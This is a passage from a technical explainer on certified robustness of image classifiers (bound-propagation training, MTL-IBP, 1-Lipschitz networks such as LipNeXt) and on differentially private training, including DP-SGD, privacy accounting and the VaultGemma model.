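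Training adjusts a network's weights to lower a loss, a number that measures its error on the training examples. If $z_i$ is the lead of the correct class's score over class i, the usual loss for one image is

$$\log\Big(1+\textstyle\sum_i e^{-z_i}\Big)$$

For robustness, the loss should be low even at the worst input in the allowed region, but finding that input is as hard as exact verification. An attack finds a bad input, though perhaps not the worst, so the loss there can only be too low. Bound propagation gives a lower limit on each lead, and the loss calculated from those limits can only be too high:

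$$L_{\text{attack}}\;\le\;L_{\text{worst}}\;\le\;L_{\text{bound}}$$

Adversarial training minimises the left-hand side. Certified training, in its original form, minimises the right-hand side.

Suppose there are two classes and the correct one leads by 2. An attack cuts the lead to 1, and interval bounds guarantee only that it stays above −1. The loss is 0.13 for the original image, 0.31 for the attacked image and 1.31 for the worst case the bounds allow. Training can lower this last loss by increasing the lead or by changing the weights to tighten the bounds.

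In the verification example, the network ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) had an interval bound of 4 but a true maximum of 2, because interval bounds don't account for the cancellation of x₂. The simpler network 2·ReLU(x₁) has the same maximum, and its interval bound is exact. Training on interval bounds favours networks that rely less on cancellation, which is probably part of the reason networks trained this way are less accurate.

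*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) measured how much accuracy a network loses on CIFAR-10 when it is trained to be provably robust. At an L-infinity limit of 2/255, an adversarially trained network classified 88.7% of unaltered images correctly and 72.4% under a strong attack, but the verifier could not prove the network robust on any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds. With certified training, the same architecture classified 79.2% of unaltered images correctly and 68.4% under attack, and was certified robust on 65.1%.

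At a perturbation limit of 8/255, certified training reduced ordinary accuracy from 73.6% to 53.7%. The resulting network had 36.7% accuracy under attack and 35.8% certified accuracy, and its true robust accuracy lies between the two. A better verifier could therefore raise the certified figure by at most 0.9 percentage points, and any further progress would have to come from a better network.

### Why looser bounds can train better

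Tighter bounds certify more images on a finished network, but in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) found that training with them produced worse networks. They trained the same digit classifier with five kinds of bounds. The tightness score in the table reflects how many images each method certifies on a normally trained network, with higher scores for tighter bounds. The last column gives certified images at an L-infinity limit of 0.3.

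| Bounds used in training | Tightness | Certified (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | 86.8 |
| hBox, a hybrid of intervals and zonotopes | 1.76 | 83.7 |
| CROWN, with intervals for hidden layers | 2.15 | 75.4 |
| Zonotopes | 3.00 | 69.8 |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2 |

The hybrid method certifies every image that intervals certify, on any network, so the best possible network for the hybrid method must score at least as well as the best one for intervals. Jovanović and colleagues conclude that good weights exist but that training with the tighter bounds fails to find them.

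One reason is that some tight bounds can jump when the weights change slightly. For an unstable ReLU whose input z lies between −1 and u, CROWN uses the line 0 as the lower bound if u is at most 1, and the line z if u is larger. When a tiny weight change moves u from 0.99 to 1.01, the lowest value on that line drops from 0 to −1. The gradient just before the jump does not reflect this drop. Zonotope bounds have no such jumps, but they respond to weight changes in a strongly non-linear way, so the gradient predicts their change well only over short steps. Interval bounds have neither the jumps nor the strong non-linearity.

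### Mixing an attack with a bound

The best recent methods combine the two losses. MTL-IBP, which De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, uses a weighted average:

$$L=(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{attack}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{bound}},\qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1$$

In the two-class example, α = 0.5 gives a loss of 0.81 and α = 0.01 gives 0.32. The average can be lower than the true worst-case loss, so a verifier still has to prove robustness after training.

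The best α depends on the radius. On CIFAR-10, it was between 0.001 and 0.01 at a radius of 2/255, where branch and bound can prove much of what interval bounds miss, and about 0.5 at 8/255, where branch and bound is less effective. At 2/255, MTL-IBP reached 80.1% standard and 63.2% certified accuracy, compared with 68.1% and 56.2% for training on interval bounds alone.

De Palma and colleagues estimated the true worst-case loss with branch and bound and found that the best models came from mixtures that overestimated it at 2/255 and underestimated it at 8/255. A closer approximation of that loss therefore doesn't necessarily produce a better model, so developers have to choose α by trial.

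### Certified training in 2026

The 2026 verification competition included a benchmark built from six MTL-IBP networks. Ladner and colleagues report results from running α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. CNN-7 is a seven-layer image classifier, and TinyImageNet is a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Dataset and L-infinity limit | Network | Standard accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) | Timed out (%) |
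|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.5 | 66.0 | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.4 | 60.3 | 14.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.2 | 35.5 | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.7 | 34.6 | 1.3 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.2 | 27.8 | 2.4 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.9 | 28.4 | 4.0 |

Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 timed out. At 2/255 the wide network has a lower certified accuracy than the ordinary CNN-7, but it is not necessarily less robust, because its true robust accuracy is between 60.3% and 74.6% and the CNN-7's is between 66.0% and 72.6%. For the competition, the benchmark's designer selected 60 of these checks, deliberately including many slow ones, and α,β-CROWN settled 38 of them.

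Giving the verifier more time rarely changes which training method looks best. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, cut the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds on CIFAR-10 and got the same set of best models. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, total verification time fell from 1,311 to 208 hours. They recommend training networks that are quick to verify instead of spending ever more time on the last few images.

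Kaulen and colleagues tuned four training methods with 300 trials each per benchmark. For perturbations of up to 8/255, the four performed about equally well, and plain interval training, introduced in 2018, was still among the best choices for users who put standard accuracy first. Published figures tend to be too high because researchers commonly choose their settings using the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues used separate images to choose settings, the results on CIFAR-10 were consistently worse.

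Certified accuracy is much lower for larger images. On ImageNet reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, the best network of De Palma and colleagues had 22.7% standard accuracy and 13.3% certified accuracy at a perturbation radius of 1/255.

SortNet, a 2022 design, has the highest certified accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 in the comparison by Melis and colleagues, at 40.4%. Its output provably cannot change by more than the L-infinity size of the change to its input. SortNet does worse than ordinary networks at 2/255, but its result at 8/255 shows that a suitable architecture can sometimes raise certified accuracy more than a better loss function can.

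### A certificate from the margin

A limit on how fast the scores can change gives a certificate directly. Let m(x) be the top class's score minus another class's score, and let K be the Lipschitz constant of m in L2 distance. Then for any change δ,

$$m(x+\delta)\;\ge\;m(x)-K\|\delta\|_2$$

so the top class stays ahead of the other class as long as $\|\delta\|_2<m(x)/K$. The certified radius is the smallest such value over all other classes. For the four-pixel classifier, m adds the top two pixels and subtracts the bottom two, so K is 2 and the margin of 1.2 gives a radius of 0.6, as before.

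In a 1-Lipschitz network, the whole list of scores has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. An attacker can lower one score while raising another, so the difference between two scores has a constant of at most √2. The certified radius is therefore the margin, the gap between the top two scores, divided by √2. A single forward pass gives both the label and the certificate.

The exact Lipschitz constant of a deep network is hard to compute, but the product of the layers' constants is an upper bound. This bound can be very loose. Suppose one layer multiplies its first input by 10 and its second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 10, so the product is 100. Together they leave the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1, and the certified radius is 100 times smaller than the true constant would allow.

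Orthogonal matrices solve this problem for the linear layers. An orthogonal matrix $W$ satisfies $W^\top W=I$ and only rotates or reflects its input, so it preserves every distance. A product of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so the product bound of 1 is exact however many there are. The activation functions between them can still shrink distances, as ReLU does when it maps every negative number to 0.

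### LipNeXt

Earlier 1-Lipschitz networks were mostly small, partly because keeping matrices orthogonal during training takes a lot of computation. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, scaled the approach to two billion parameters. Their network stores a list of numbers, called channels, at each position in the image. Each block computes

$$Z=\sigma\big(M R^\top S(R(X+p))+b\big)$$

R and M are orthogonal matrices that mix the channels at each position, S moves some channels to neighbouring positions, and σ is the activation function. The learned constants p and b do not affect the distance between two inputs.

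An ordinary training step adds a small correction to a matrix, which would make it no longer orthogonal. Many earlier methods therefore trained unconstrained weights and converted them to an orthogonal matrix at each step. LipNeXt stays on the orthogonal manifold, the set of all orthogonal matrices, by multiplying instead of adding:

$$W_{\text{new}}=W\,e^{\Delta},\qquad \Delta^\top=-\Delta$$

The factor $e^{\Delta}$ is always a rotation because $(e^{\Delta})^\top e^{\Delta}=e^{-\Delta}e^{\Delta}=I$. Computing it exactly is slow, but training steps in large networks are small, so $I+\Delta+\Delta^2/2$ is usually close enough. For a rotation by 0.01 radians in two dimensions, this approximation stretches lengths by about one part in a billion.

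Such errors build up over many steps and multiply from layer to layer. If each of the three matrices in a block stretched lengths by 0.1%, a network of 32 blocks could stretch them by 10%, and its certificates would be wrong. LipNeXt therefore replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one at the end of each pass through the training data.

Image networks usually combine neighbouring positions with convolutions, which take a weighted sum over a small window. Hu and colleagues state that a single-channel convolution that wraps around at the image's edges preserves all distances only if it has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and possibly flips its sign. The theorem is too broad as printed, because the weights 2/3, 2/3 and −1/3 on a ring of three pixels also preserve all distances. It holds for windows no wider than half the image,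 which covers ordinary convolutions.

LipNeXt therefore uses only shifts. It moves a sixteenth of the channels one position in each of the four directions and leaves the rest in place. On CIFAR-10, removing the shifts reduced standard accuracy from 85.0% to 62.2%, and shifting all channels reduced it to 79.0%.

The activation function takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the others unchanged. Unlike ReLU, it keeps the size of every number and discards only some of the signs. It can also reproduce an activation common in earlier 1-Lipschitz networks, which sorts numbers in pairs. Rotating a pair by 45 degrees, taking the absolute value of the coordinate that holds the difference, and rotating back sorts the pair.

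The table compares ImageNet results. Each cell gives standard accuracy and then certified accuracy, in percent. LipNeXt uses a separately trained network for each L2 radius.

| Network | Parameters | Radius 36/255 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6 / 35.0 | 18.8 / 14.2 |
| BRONet, with synthetic training images | 86 million | 52.3 / 40.7 | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9 / 40.3 | 40.2 / 21.1 |
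| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0 / 41.2 | 41.0 / 22.4 |

The gain at radius 1 is large, but at 36/255 the larger LipNeXt certifies only half a percentage point more than BRONet. It has about 23 times as many parameters as BRONet, although it used no synthetic images. Larger models also need more data. On CIFAR-10, larger versions of LipNeXt lost certified accuracy at the larger radii until the researchers added synthetic images.

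### Compared with randomized smoothing

At an L2 radius of 1 on ImageNet, LipNeXt certifies 22.4% of images, far fewer than smoothing does. Cohen and colleagues reached 37% with smoothing in 2019, and *DensePure* later reached 67%. At a radius of 36/255 (about 0.14), the full smoothing certificate in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* covered 56.1%, compared with 41.2% for LipNeXt.

In return, LipNeXt needs only one forward pass per image, where smoothing needs thousands, and its certificates have no sampling error. Hu and colleagues argue that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate is too high for security-critical uses. Whether these advantages outweigh a large loss of accuracy depends on the application. Running 10,000 passes is too slow for a system that has to answer in milliseconds, but practical for checking a few important images offline.

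Each score $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ of a smoothed classifier is also 1-Lipschitz, so 1-Lipschitz functions can classify ImageNet much better than LipNeXt does. Smoothing makes the scores 1-Lipschitz by averaging over noise, while LipNeXt constrains every layer to be 1-Lipschitz.

### Is the loss of accuracy unavoidable?

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a problem in which robustness and accuracy conflict. Each input has a label of +1 or −1 and one strong feature that equals the label 95% of the time. It also has d weak features, each equal to the label times 3/√d plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. The sign of the weak features' average matches the label 99.9% of the time.

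An attacker can make every weak feature point to the wrong label by shifting each one by 6/√d, which is tiny when d is large. An attacked input of class −1 with a correct strong feature then looks exactly like an unaltered input of class +1 with a wrong one. Inputs with a wrong strong feature make up 5% of the data, so a classifier with 99% standard accuracy can misclassify at most a fifth of them. Under attack, it therefore gets at most a fifth of the other 95% right, and its robust accuracy is at most 19%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

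Real images may not have this structure. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the distances between images of different classes. In CIFAR-10's training set, the closest pair was about 54/255 apart in L-infinity distance, so regions of 8/255 around the images do not overlap. If two classes A and B are at least 2r apart, the function

$$f(x)=\frac{\text{distance to }B-\text{distance to }A}{2r}$$

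has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/r. It is at least 1 on every image in A and at most −1 on every image in B, so its sign classifies all of them correctly with a certified radius of r. Accuracy and robustness are therefore compatible on those images, and Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues attribute the observed trade-off to training methods. But a function built from known images may classify new ones badly, and the argument offers no way to find one that generalises.

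Network size could be another obstacle. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider a network with p parameters that fits n training examples with d coordinates each, including random noise in the labels. Under their assumptions about the data, and with inputs scaled to a typical length of 1, its Lipschitz constant L must be at least roughly

$$L\gtrsim\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

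In high dimensions, a smooth function is nearly constant over most inputs. The chance that it differs noticeably from its average at a random input is about $e^{-d/L^2}$, so the chance that it matches $n$ noisy labels is about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A network with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^p$ distinguishable functions, so one is likely to fit the labels only if $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$.

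For ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, a Lipschitz constant of 1 would need about 190 billion parameters, but it would give robustness over distances comparable to those between unrelated images. ImageNet photographs lie very roughly 100 from the average image in L2 distance, so robustness within a radius of 1 requires a constant of only about 100 on the law's scale, which lowers the estimate to around 20 million parameters. The law omits constant factors and concerns the fit to training data, but by this estimate a lack of parameters does not explain why a two-billion-parameter LipNeXt classifies only 41% of clean images correctly.

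## How does differential privacy limit what a model reveals about its training data?

Differential privacy protects a model's training data, while smoothing and verification protect its predictions. Attackers can sometimes recover training data. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) cites an attack that reconstructed images from a facial recognition system.

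### Two datasets that differ in one item

Let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except for one item, such as an image or a person's records. Let A be a training algorithm that uses randomness, so that two runs on the same data produce different models. A satisfies (ε, δ)-DP if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outcomes,

$$\Pr[A(D)\in S]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D')\in S]+\delta$$

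Suppose one training item contains a phone number, and training without that item has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a model that completes a certain sentence with the number. If training is differentially private with ε = 2 and a negligible δ, including the item can raise that chance to at most 7.4 in a million.

The simplest example, randomized response, dates from 1965 and was designed for sensitive survey questions. Each respondent flips a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. Otherwise, a second flip decides between "yes" and "no". A respondent therefore gives the true answer with probability 3/4 and the false one with probability 1/4. Any given answer is three times as likely when it is true as when it is false, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1, and δ is 0. No single answer proves what is true of the respondent, but the researcher can still estimate the share of people whose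 true answer is "yes".

The term δ allows rare outcomes that break the ratio limit. It must be much smaller than 1/n, where n is the number of records. Otherwise, an algorithm could publish one record at random, completely exposing somebody every time, and still satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n.

### An attacker's test

In a membership inference attack, the attacker looks at a model and guesses whether a particular record was in its training data. *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Kulynych and Honkela, 2026) describes a strong attacker who knows the training algorithm and all the other records. The true-positive rate (TPR) is how often the attacker says "yes" when the record was used, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is how often they say "yes" when it wasn't.

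If S is the set of models for which the attacker says "yes", the definition of DP becomes a limit on the attack. Applying it to the answer "no" gives another limit:

$$\mathrm{TPR}\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathrm{FPR}+\delta,\qquad \mathrm{TPR}\le 1-e^{-\varepsilon}(1-\mathrm{FPR}-\delta)$$

An attacker who guesses at random with a false-positive rate of 1% also has a true-positive rate of 1%. For the same false-positive rate, and ignoring δ, an ε of 2 limits the true-positive rate to 7.4%. An ε of 8 limits it only to 99.97%, so by itself that guarantee rules out almost nothing.

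### Why the guarantee lasts

The definition assumes nothing about what the attacker knows. Older methods of anonymising data removed names, on the assumption that the remaining details were harmless. Cyffers (2025), in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*, recalls that postcode, birth date and sex alone singled out 87.1% of respondents in the 1990 US census, so anyone with a second list that included names could re-identify them. DP compares two datasets that share everything except one item, so its limit holds even if the attacker knows all the other training data or, as Abadi and colleagues point out, controls it.

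Later processing cannot weaken the guarantee, as long as it doesn't use the private data again. A developer can compress the model, fine-tune it on other data or publish its answers. The guarantee still holds because any statement about the processed model is also a statement about the original model, and the definition of differential privacy covers all such statements.

Budgets also add up in a predictable way. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, gives the example of an employer who sees how many staff are receiving cancer treatment. One such count reveals nobody's illness, but a count that rises by one on the day a new employee starts does. If each count carries enough noise to satisfy DP, with budgets ε₁ and ε₂, the probability ratios multiply:

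$$e^{\varepsilon_1}\cdot e^{\varepsilon_2}=e^{\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2}$$

So the two counts together satisfy DP with budget ε₁ + ε₂. Many other privacy measures lack this property. For example, k-anonymity makes each record indistinguishable from at least k − 1 others, but Cyffers notes that two k-anonymous releases of the same data can together identify a person.

### Training with DP-SGD

One could train a network normally and add noise to the finished weights. But Abadi and colleagues explain that there is generally no tight limit on how much one example can change those weights, and enough noise to cover the worst case would ruin the model. Their algorithm, DP-SGD, limits each example's influence during training instead. It modifies stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights using the average gradient of a small batch of examples. Each step of DP-SGD works as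 follows:

1. Put each training example in the batch independently, with probability q.
2. Compute the gradient g of each example separately, and shorten it to L2 length C if it is longer: $g/\max(1,\|g\|_2/C)$.
3. Add up these clipped gradients, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum.
4. Divide by the expected batch size and move the weights a small distance in the opposite direction.

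With C = 1, clipping shortens the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, to (0.6, 0.8) and leaves (0.3, 0.4) unchanged. Without clipping, a single unusual example could contribute an arbitrarily large gradient, and no fixed amount of noise would hide it. Clipping has to happen before the gradients are added together, because clipping only the average would still let one huge gradient determine its direction.

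Once each example's gradient is clipped to norm at most C, adding or removing one example changes the sum of the gradients by at most C. Without noise, an attacker who knows all the other examples could still detect that change exactly. The noise has standard deviation σC, so the largest possible change is 1/σ standard deviations, whatever C is. A smaller C means less noise, but it also shortens more gradients.

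The amount of noise does not depend on the batch size, so it matters less in a larger batch. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (*VaultGemma*, 2025) used about 518,000 text sequences per step to train a language model privately. Handling each gradient separately also takes a lot of computation. Balle and McKenna (2025) write in *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy* that the method is hard to implement correctly and efficiently for large models.

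### What random batches add

An example affects a step only if it is in the batch, and the attacker does not know whether it was. Let P₀ be the probability of some result when the example is absent from the batch, and P₁ the probability when it is present. If the step satisfies DP with budget ε for the examples in the batch, P₁ is at most e^ε P₀. With random sampling, the overall probability of the result is then

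$$(1-q)P_0+qP_1\;\le\;\big(1+q(e^{\varepsilon}-1)\big)P_0$$

so the budget falls from ε to $\ln(1+q(e^{\varepsilon}-1))$. If each example has a 1% chance of being in the batch, an ε of 1 falls to 0.017, but an ε of 8 falls only to 3.4. Sampling therefore helps most when each step is already fairly private.

The calculation requires independent sampling, but most training software shuffles the dataset and cuts it into equal batches, which is faster. Abadi and colleagues also shuffled, although their proof assumed independent sampling. Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024), in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, showed that the difference can be large. For one pass through the data in 10,000 steps, with σ = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, independent sampling gives an ε below 1.96. Shuffling gives at least 10.99, practically the same as going through the data in a fixed order. One reason is that shuffling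 puts each example in exactly one fixed-size batch, so batches made up entirely of records the attacker knows can help reveal which batch contains the target.

Many published values of ε are calculated with the formula for independent sampling even though the models were trained on shuffled data, so they can greatly overstate the protection. In *Scalable DP-SGD*, Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024) found substantial gaps between the privacy guarantees of the two methods when training makes several passes over the data, too. They also developed a practical way to sample independently at large scale.

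### Adding up thousands of steps

Adding up the ε of every training step gives a valid but very pessimistic bound on the total privacy loss. At ε = 0.01 per step, 10,000 steps add up to an ε of 100. The loss would reach that total only if the noise favoured the attacker at every step. In one of Steinke's examples with k noisy releases, this happens with probability 2⁻ᵏ.

Better accounting treats the leak as a random quantity. The privacy loss of an outcome is the logarithm of its probability under D divided by its probability under D′. It is positive when the outcome points towards D and negative when it points towards D′. For Gaussian noise that is σ times the largest possible change, the privacy loss follows a bell curve with

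$$\text{mean}=\frac{1}{2\sigma^2},\qquad \text{standard deviation}=\frac{1}{\sigma}$$

When σ = 100, the privacy loss from a single step is typically about 0.01, positive or negative. Over 10,000 such steps without sampling, these losses mostly cancel, and their total has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.

A theorem from 2010, known as advanced composition, uses this cancellation. As Gopi, Lee and Wutschitz (2021), in *Numerical Composition of Differential Privacy*, state it, k steps with budget ε each have a total budget of

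$$\varepsilon\sqrt{2k\ln(1/\delta')}+k\varepsilon(e^{\varepsilon}-1)$$

at the price of adding δ′ to the overall δ. For 10,000 steps at 0.01 and δ′ = 10⁻⁵, the total falls from 100 to 5.8.

Advanced composition uses only each step's ε and δ, so it ignores the shape of the noise. The moments accountant of Abadi and colleagues uses more information. For a range of values λ, it bounds the average of e raised to λ times the privacy loss. It then adds the logarithms of these bounds across steps and converts the totals into an ε and a δ. For 10,000 steps with q = 0.01, σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, this tighter analysis reduced the proven ε from 9.34 to 1.26 without any change to the training run.

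The final conversion still loses some precision. Numerical accountants avoid this by computing the whole distribution of the total privacy loss. The distribution of a sum of independent quantities is the convolution of their distributions, which computers can calculate quickly with the fast Fourier transform. Gopi and colleagues obtained upper and lower bounds on ε that are nearly equal. In the example from Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, a numerical accountant gives ε = 1.96, while Rényi DP, the successor to the moments accountant, gives 3.43.

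However, *Can Rényi Accountants Beat Lossless Accountants for DP-SGD?* (Bok, 2026) shows that Rényi DP gives a smaller ε than a numerical accountant in a range of settings where batches of a fixed size are drawn at random and datasets differ by the replacement of one record. A numerical accountant must use a single worst case that covers every value of ε at once, whereas Rényi DP can use a different, less pessimistic one for each λ. A published ε is therefore an upper limit that a better proof may lower.

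All these accountants assume that the attacker sees the result of every training step. Developers often release only the final model, but according to Bok, the tighter bounds for that case rely on restrictive assumptions that neural networks do not satisfy, such as a convex loss function.

### One pair or the whole curve

A numerical accountant produces a curve with a different ε for every δ, and publishing only one point on it discards much of the guarantee. Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, examined an image classifier trained with ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵. At a false-positive rate of 10%, the published pair limits an attacker's true-positive rate only to 99.95%, while the full curve limits it to 61%.

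They propose reporting a single number μ instead. A model satisfies μ-Gaussian DP if detecting a record is at least as hard as telling, from one draw, whether a bell curve of width 1 is centred at 0 or at μ. In symbols, the limit is

$$\mathrm{TPR}\le\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{FPR})+\mu\big)$$

The table shows this formula's results at a false-positive rate of 1%, using the values of μ that Gomez and colleagues give for each ε at δ = 10⁻⁵.

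| ε | μ | Highest TPR allowed by the pair (%) | Highest TPR allowed by μ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 7.4 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 54.6 | 8.0 |
| 8 | 1.67 | 99.97 | 26 |

The way a guarantee is reported hardly matters for small ε, but at ε = 8 it determines whether the guarantee looks worthless or moderate. Gomez and colleagues found that μ describes the privacy of DP-SGD almost perfectly when σ is at least 2 and training takes at least 400 steps. Reporting μ also makes models easier to compare. For example, Gaussian noise with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ is more private than Gaussian noise with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵, even though its ε is larger.

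### What counts as one item

The unit of privacy is the data that D has and D′ lacks. It can be a text sequence, a document or everything a person contributed, and the same ε gives a very different guarantee in each case.

Suppose the unit of privacy is a text sequence and ε is 2. If a phone number occurs in only one sequence, the model can be at most e² (about 7.4) times as likely to reveal it as if that sequence had been left out of training. If the number occurs in fifty sequences, removing it means removing all fifty, and the permitted ratio grows to e¹⁰⁰. That bound is too large to be useful, so a model could memorize the number without violating its guarantee.

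Repetition is common in real training data. The guarantee in *VaultGemma* covers sequences of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) and counts repeated sequences as separate units. The training mixture could include the same document up to seven times. Making each person the unit would solve this problem, but the developer would have to know whose data is whose. That may be unclear for text from the web, which often mentions people who didn't write it. *Practical Considerations for Differential Privacy* (Amin, Kulesza and Vassilvitskii, 2024) argues that applying DP in practice brings back some of the messy privacy questions it was meant to avoid. The experts consulted for *We Need a Standard* (2025) named the unit, along with ε and δ, among the essential facts to report about a DP system.

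### How large can epsilon be?

Critics say that large values of ε are meaningless and let companies advertise privacy they do not provide. Cyffers recounts that Apple advertised an ε of 1 for its first use of DP but allowed 16 per day, so the total could reach 112 in a week. The US Census Bureau also drew criticism when it announced an ε of 19.61 for the 2020 census data used to draw electoral districts.

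In *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε*, Terada, Ito and colleagues (2026) found that the census figure of 19.61 came from adding two budgets, 17.14 for people and 2.47 for housing units. Combining the budgets before converting them to ε gives 17.44. They also calculated that, at a false-positive rate of 1%, the original guarantee is as strict as an ε of 4.25 with δ = 0, which allows an attacker a true-positive rate of about 70%. This is much better protection than 19.61 suggests, but it is not strong.

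Cyffers replies to the critics that the difficulty lies in quantifying privacy. Any sound measure has to estimate how much an attacker could learn, and people are poor at judging such probabilities. Methods that offer no ε are not safer as a result. InstaHide, for example, was still promoted for its privacy guarantees after researchers had shown that an attacker might reconstruct the data in full. Cyffers therefore wants the burden of proof reversed, so that anyone who claims privacy without DP has to justify the claim.

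Cyffers also argues that a fairly large ε can still protect people when there are many possible outcomes. With randomized response and two possible answers, an ε of 5 means a respondent tells the truth 99.3% of the time. If the question is which of 3,790 emoji someone used, the same ε means a true answer only 3.8% of the time. The example is sound, but it also shows that ε by itself gives little information about how well people are protected. A large ε does not prove that protection is missing, but anyone who claims protection needs further evidence, such as the full curve.

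Defenders of DP disagree on this point. Cyffers would keep (ε, δ) as the common format because he thinks only the order of magnitude matters, and does not consider a slightly loose conversion a serious concern. But the gap in the table between 99.97% and 26% is wide, so Gomez and colleagues have the stronger case for large budgets.

Cyffers argues more persuasively that treating a small ε as a goal in itself is dangerous, because developers can lower ε by changing what the guarantee covers. Label DP, for instance, protects only the label of each training example. Developers of a model that predicts a disease from health records could report a small ε for the diagnosis, while the guarantee left everything else in the records unprotected.

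## What does private training cost, and what does it leave exposed?

The best evidence on the cost of private training comes from VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model that Google trained from scratch with DP-SGD and released in September 2025. No larger language model trained this way seems to have appeared since. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026) still presented VaultGemma as the example of DP at production scale, and *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Noor, Lyu and Jiang, November 2026) used it as the privately pretrained model.

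### VaultGemma

Google trained VaultGemma on the 13-trillion-token dataset it had used for Gemma 2, one of its ordinary open models. Its differential privacy guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Training took 100,000 steps with an expected batch of 517,989 sequences and a noise multiplier σ of 0.614. The model processed about 53 trillion tokens, or roughly four passes through the data.

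With σ at 0.614, the noise on each coordinate is smaller than the largest contribution one sequence can make, so an attacker who knew which batch contained a sequence would have a fair chance of detecting it. Most of the protection comes from random sampling, because each sequence has about one chance in 24,500 of being in a given batch.

The dataset contains about 12.7 billion sequences (n), so δ is close to 1/n, but ideally δ should be much smaller. A δ this large matters less for DP-SGD than for an algorithm that might publish a whole record. By a rough calculation from the published settings, the same training run also satisfies ε = 4 with a δ about ten thousand times smaller.

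The table compares VaultGemma's scores, in percent, with those of two non-private models. GPT-2 dates from 2019.

| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |

Google describes VaultGemma as comparable to non-private models from about five years earlier, but it does clearly worse than GPT-2 on HellaSwag. Gemma 3 also has a newer design and training recipe than VaultGemma, so privacy does not explain the whole gap between them.

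Google tested the model for memorisation by giving it 50 tokens from each of about a million samples of training text and comparing its continuation with the next 50. No continuation matched the training text, either exactly or with differences of up to 10%. Every non-private Gemma model in the comparison reproduced some of its training text.

### Why the batches are so large

With clipping norm C and d parameters, the noise that DP-SGD adds to the summed gradient has a typical total length of σC√d. Dividing by the batch size B gives its length in the average gradient:

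$$\frac{\sigma\sqrt d}{B}\,C$$

For a billion parameters, √d is about 31,600. With VaultGemma's σ and batch size, the noise is about 0.04 times the clipping norm. With the same σ and a batch of 1,000 sequences, it would be about 19 times the clipping norm. The average clipped gradient can't be longer than the clipping norm. A smaller batch makes each sequence less likely to be chosen, so the same ε would allow a somewhat smaller σ, but the reduction would be far less than the 500-fold one needed to bring the noise back to 0.04 times the clipping norm.

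McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, measured how differential privacy changes the best way to train a language model. Scaling laws predict a model's loss from its size and the resources used to train it. McKenna and colleagues trained models of up to 778 million parameters at 18 levels of σ/B, which they call the noise-batch ratio, and fitted a function that predicts the loss from that ratio, the model size and the number of steps. They could then calculate the ratio for any combination of ε, dataset and batch size without training another model.

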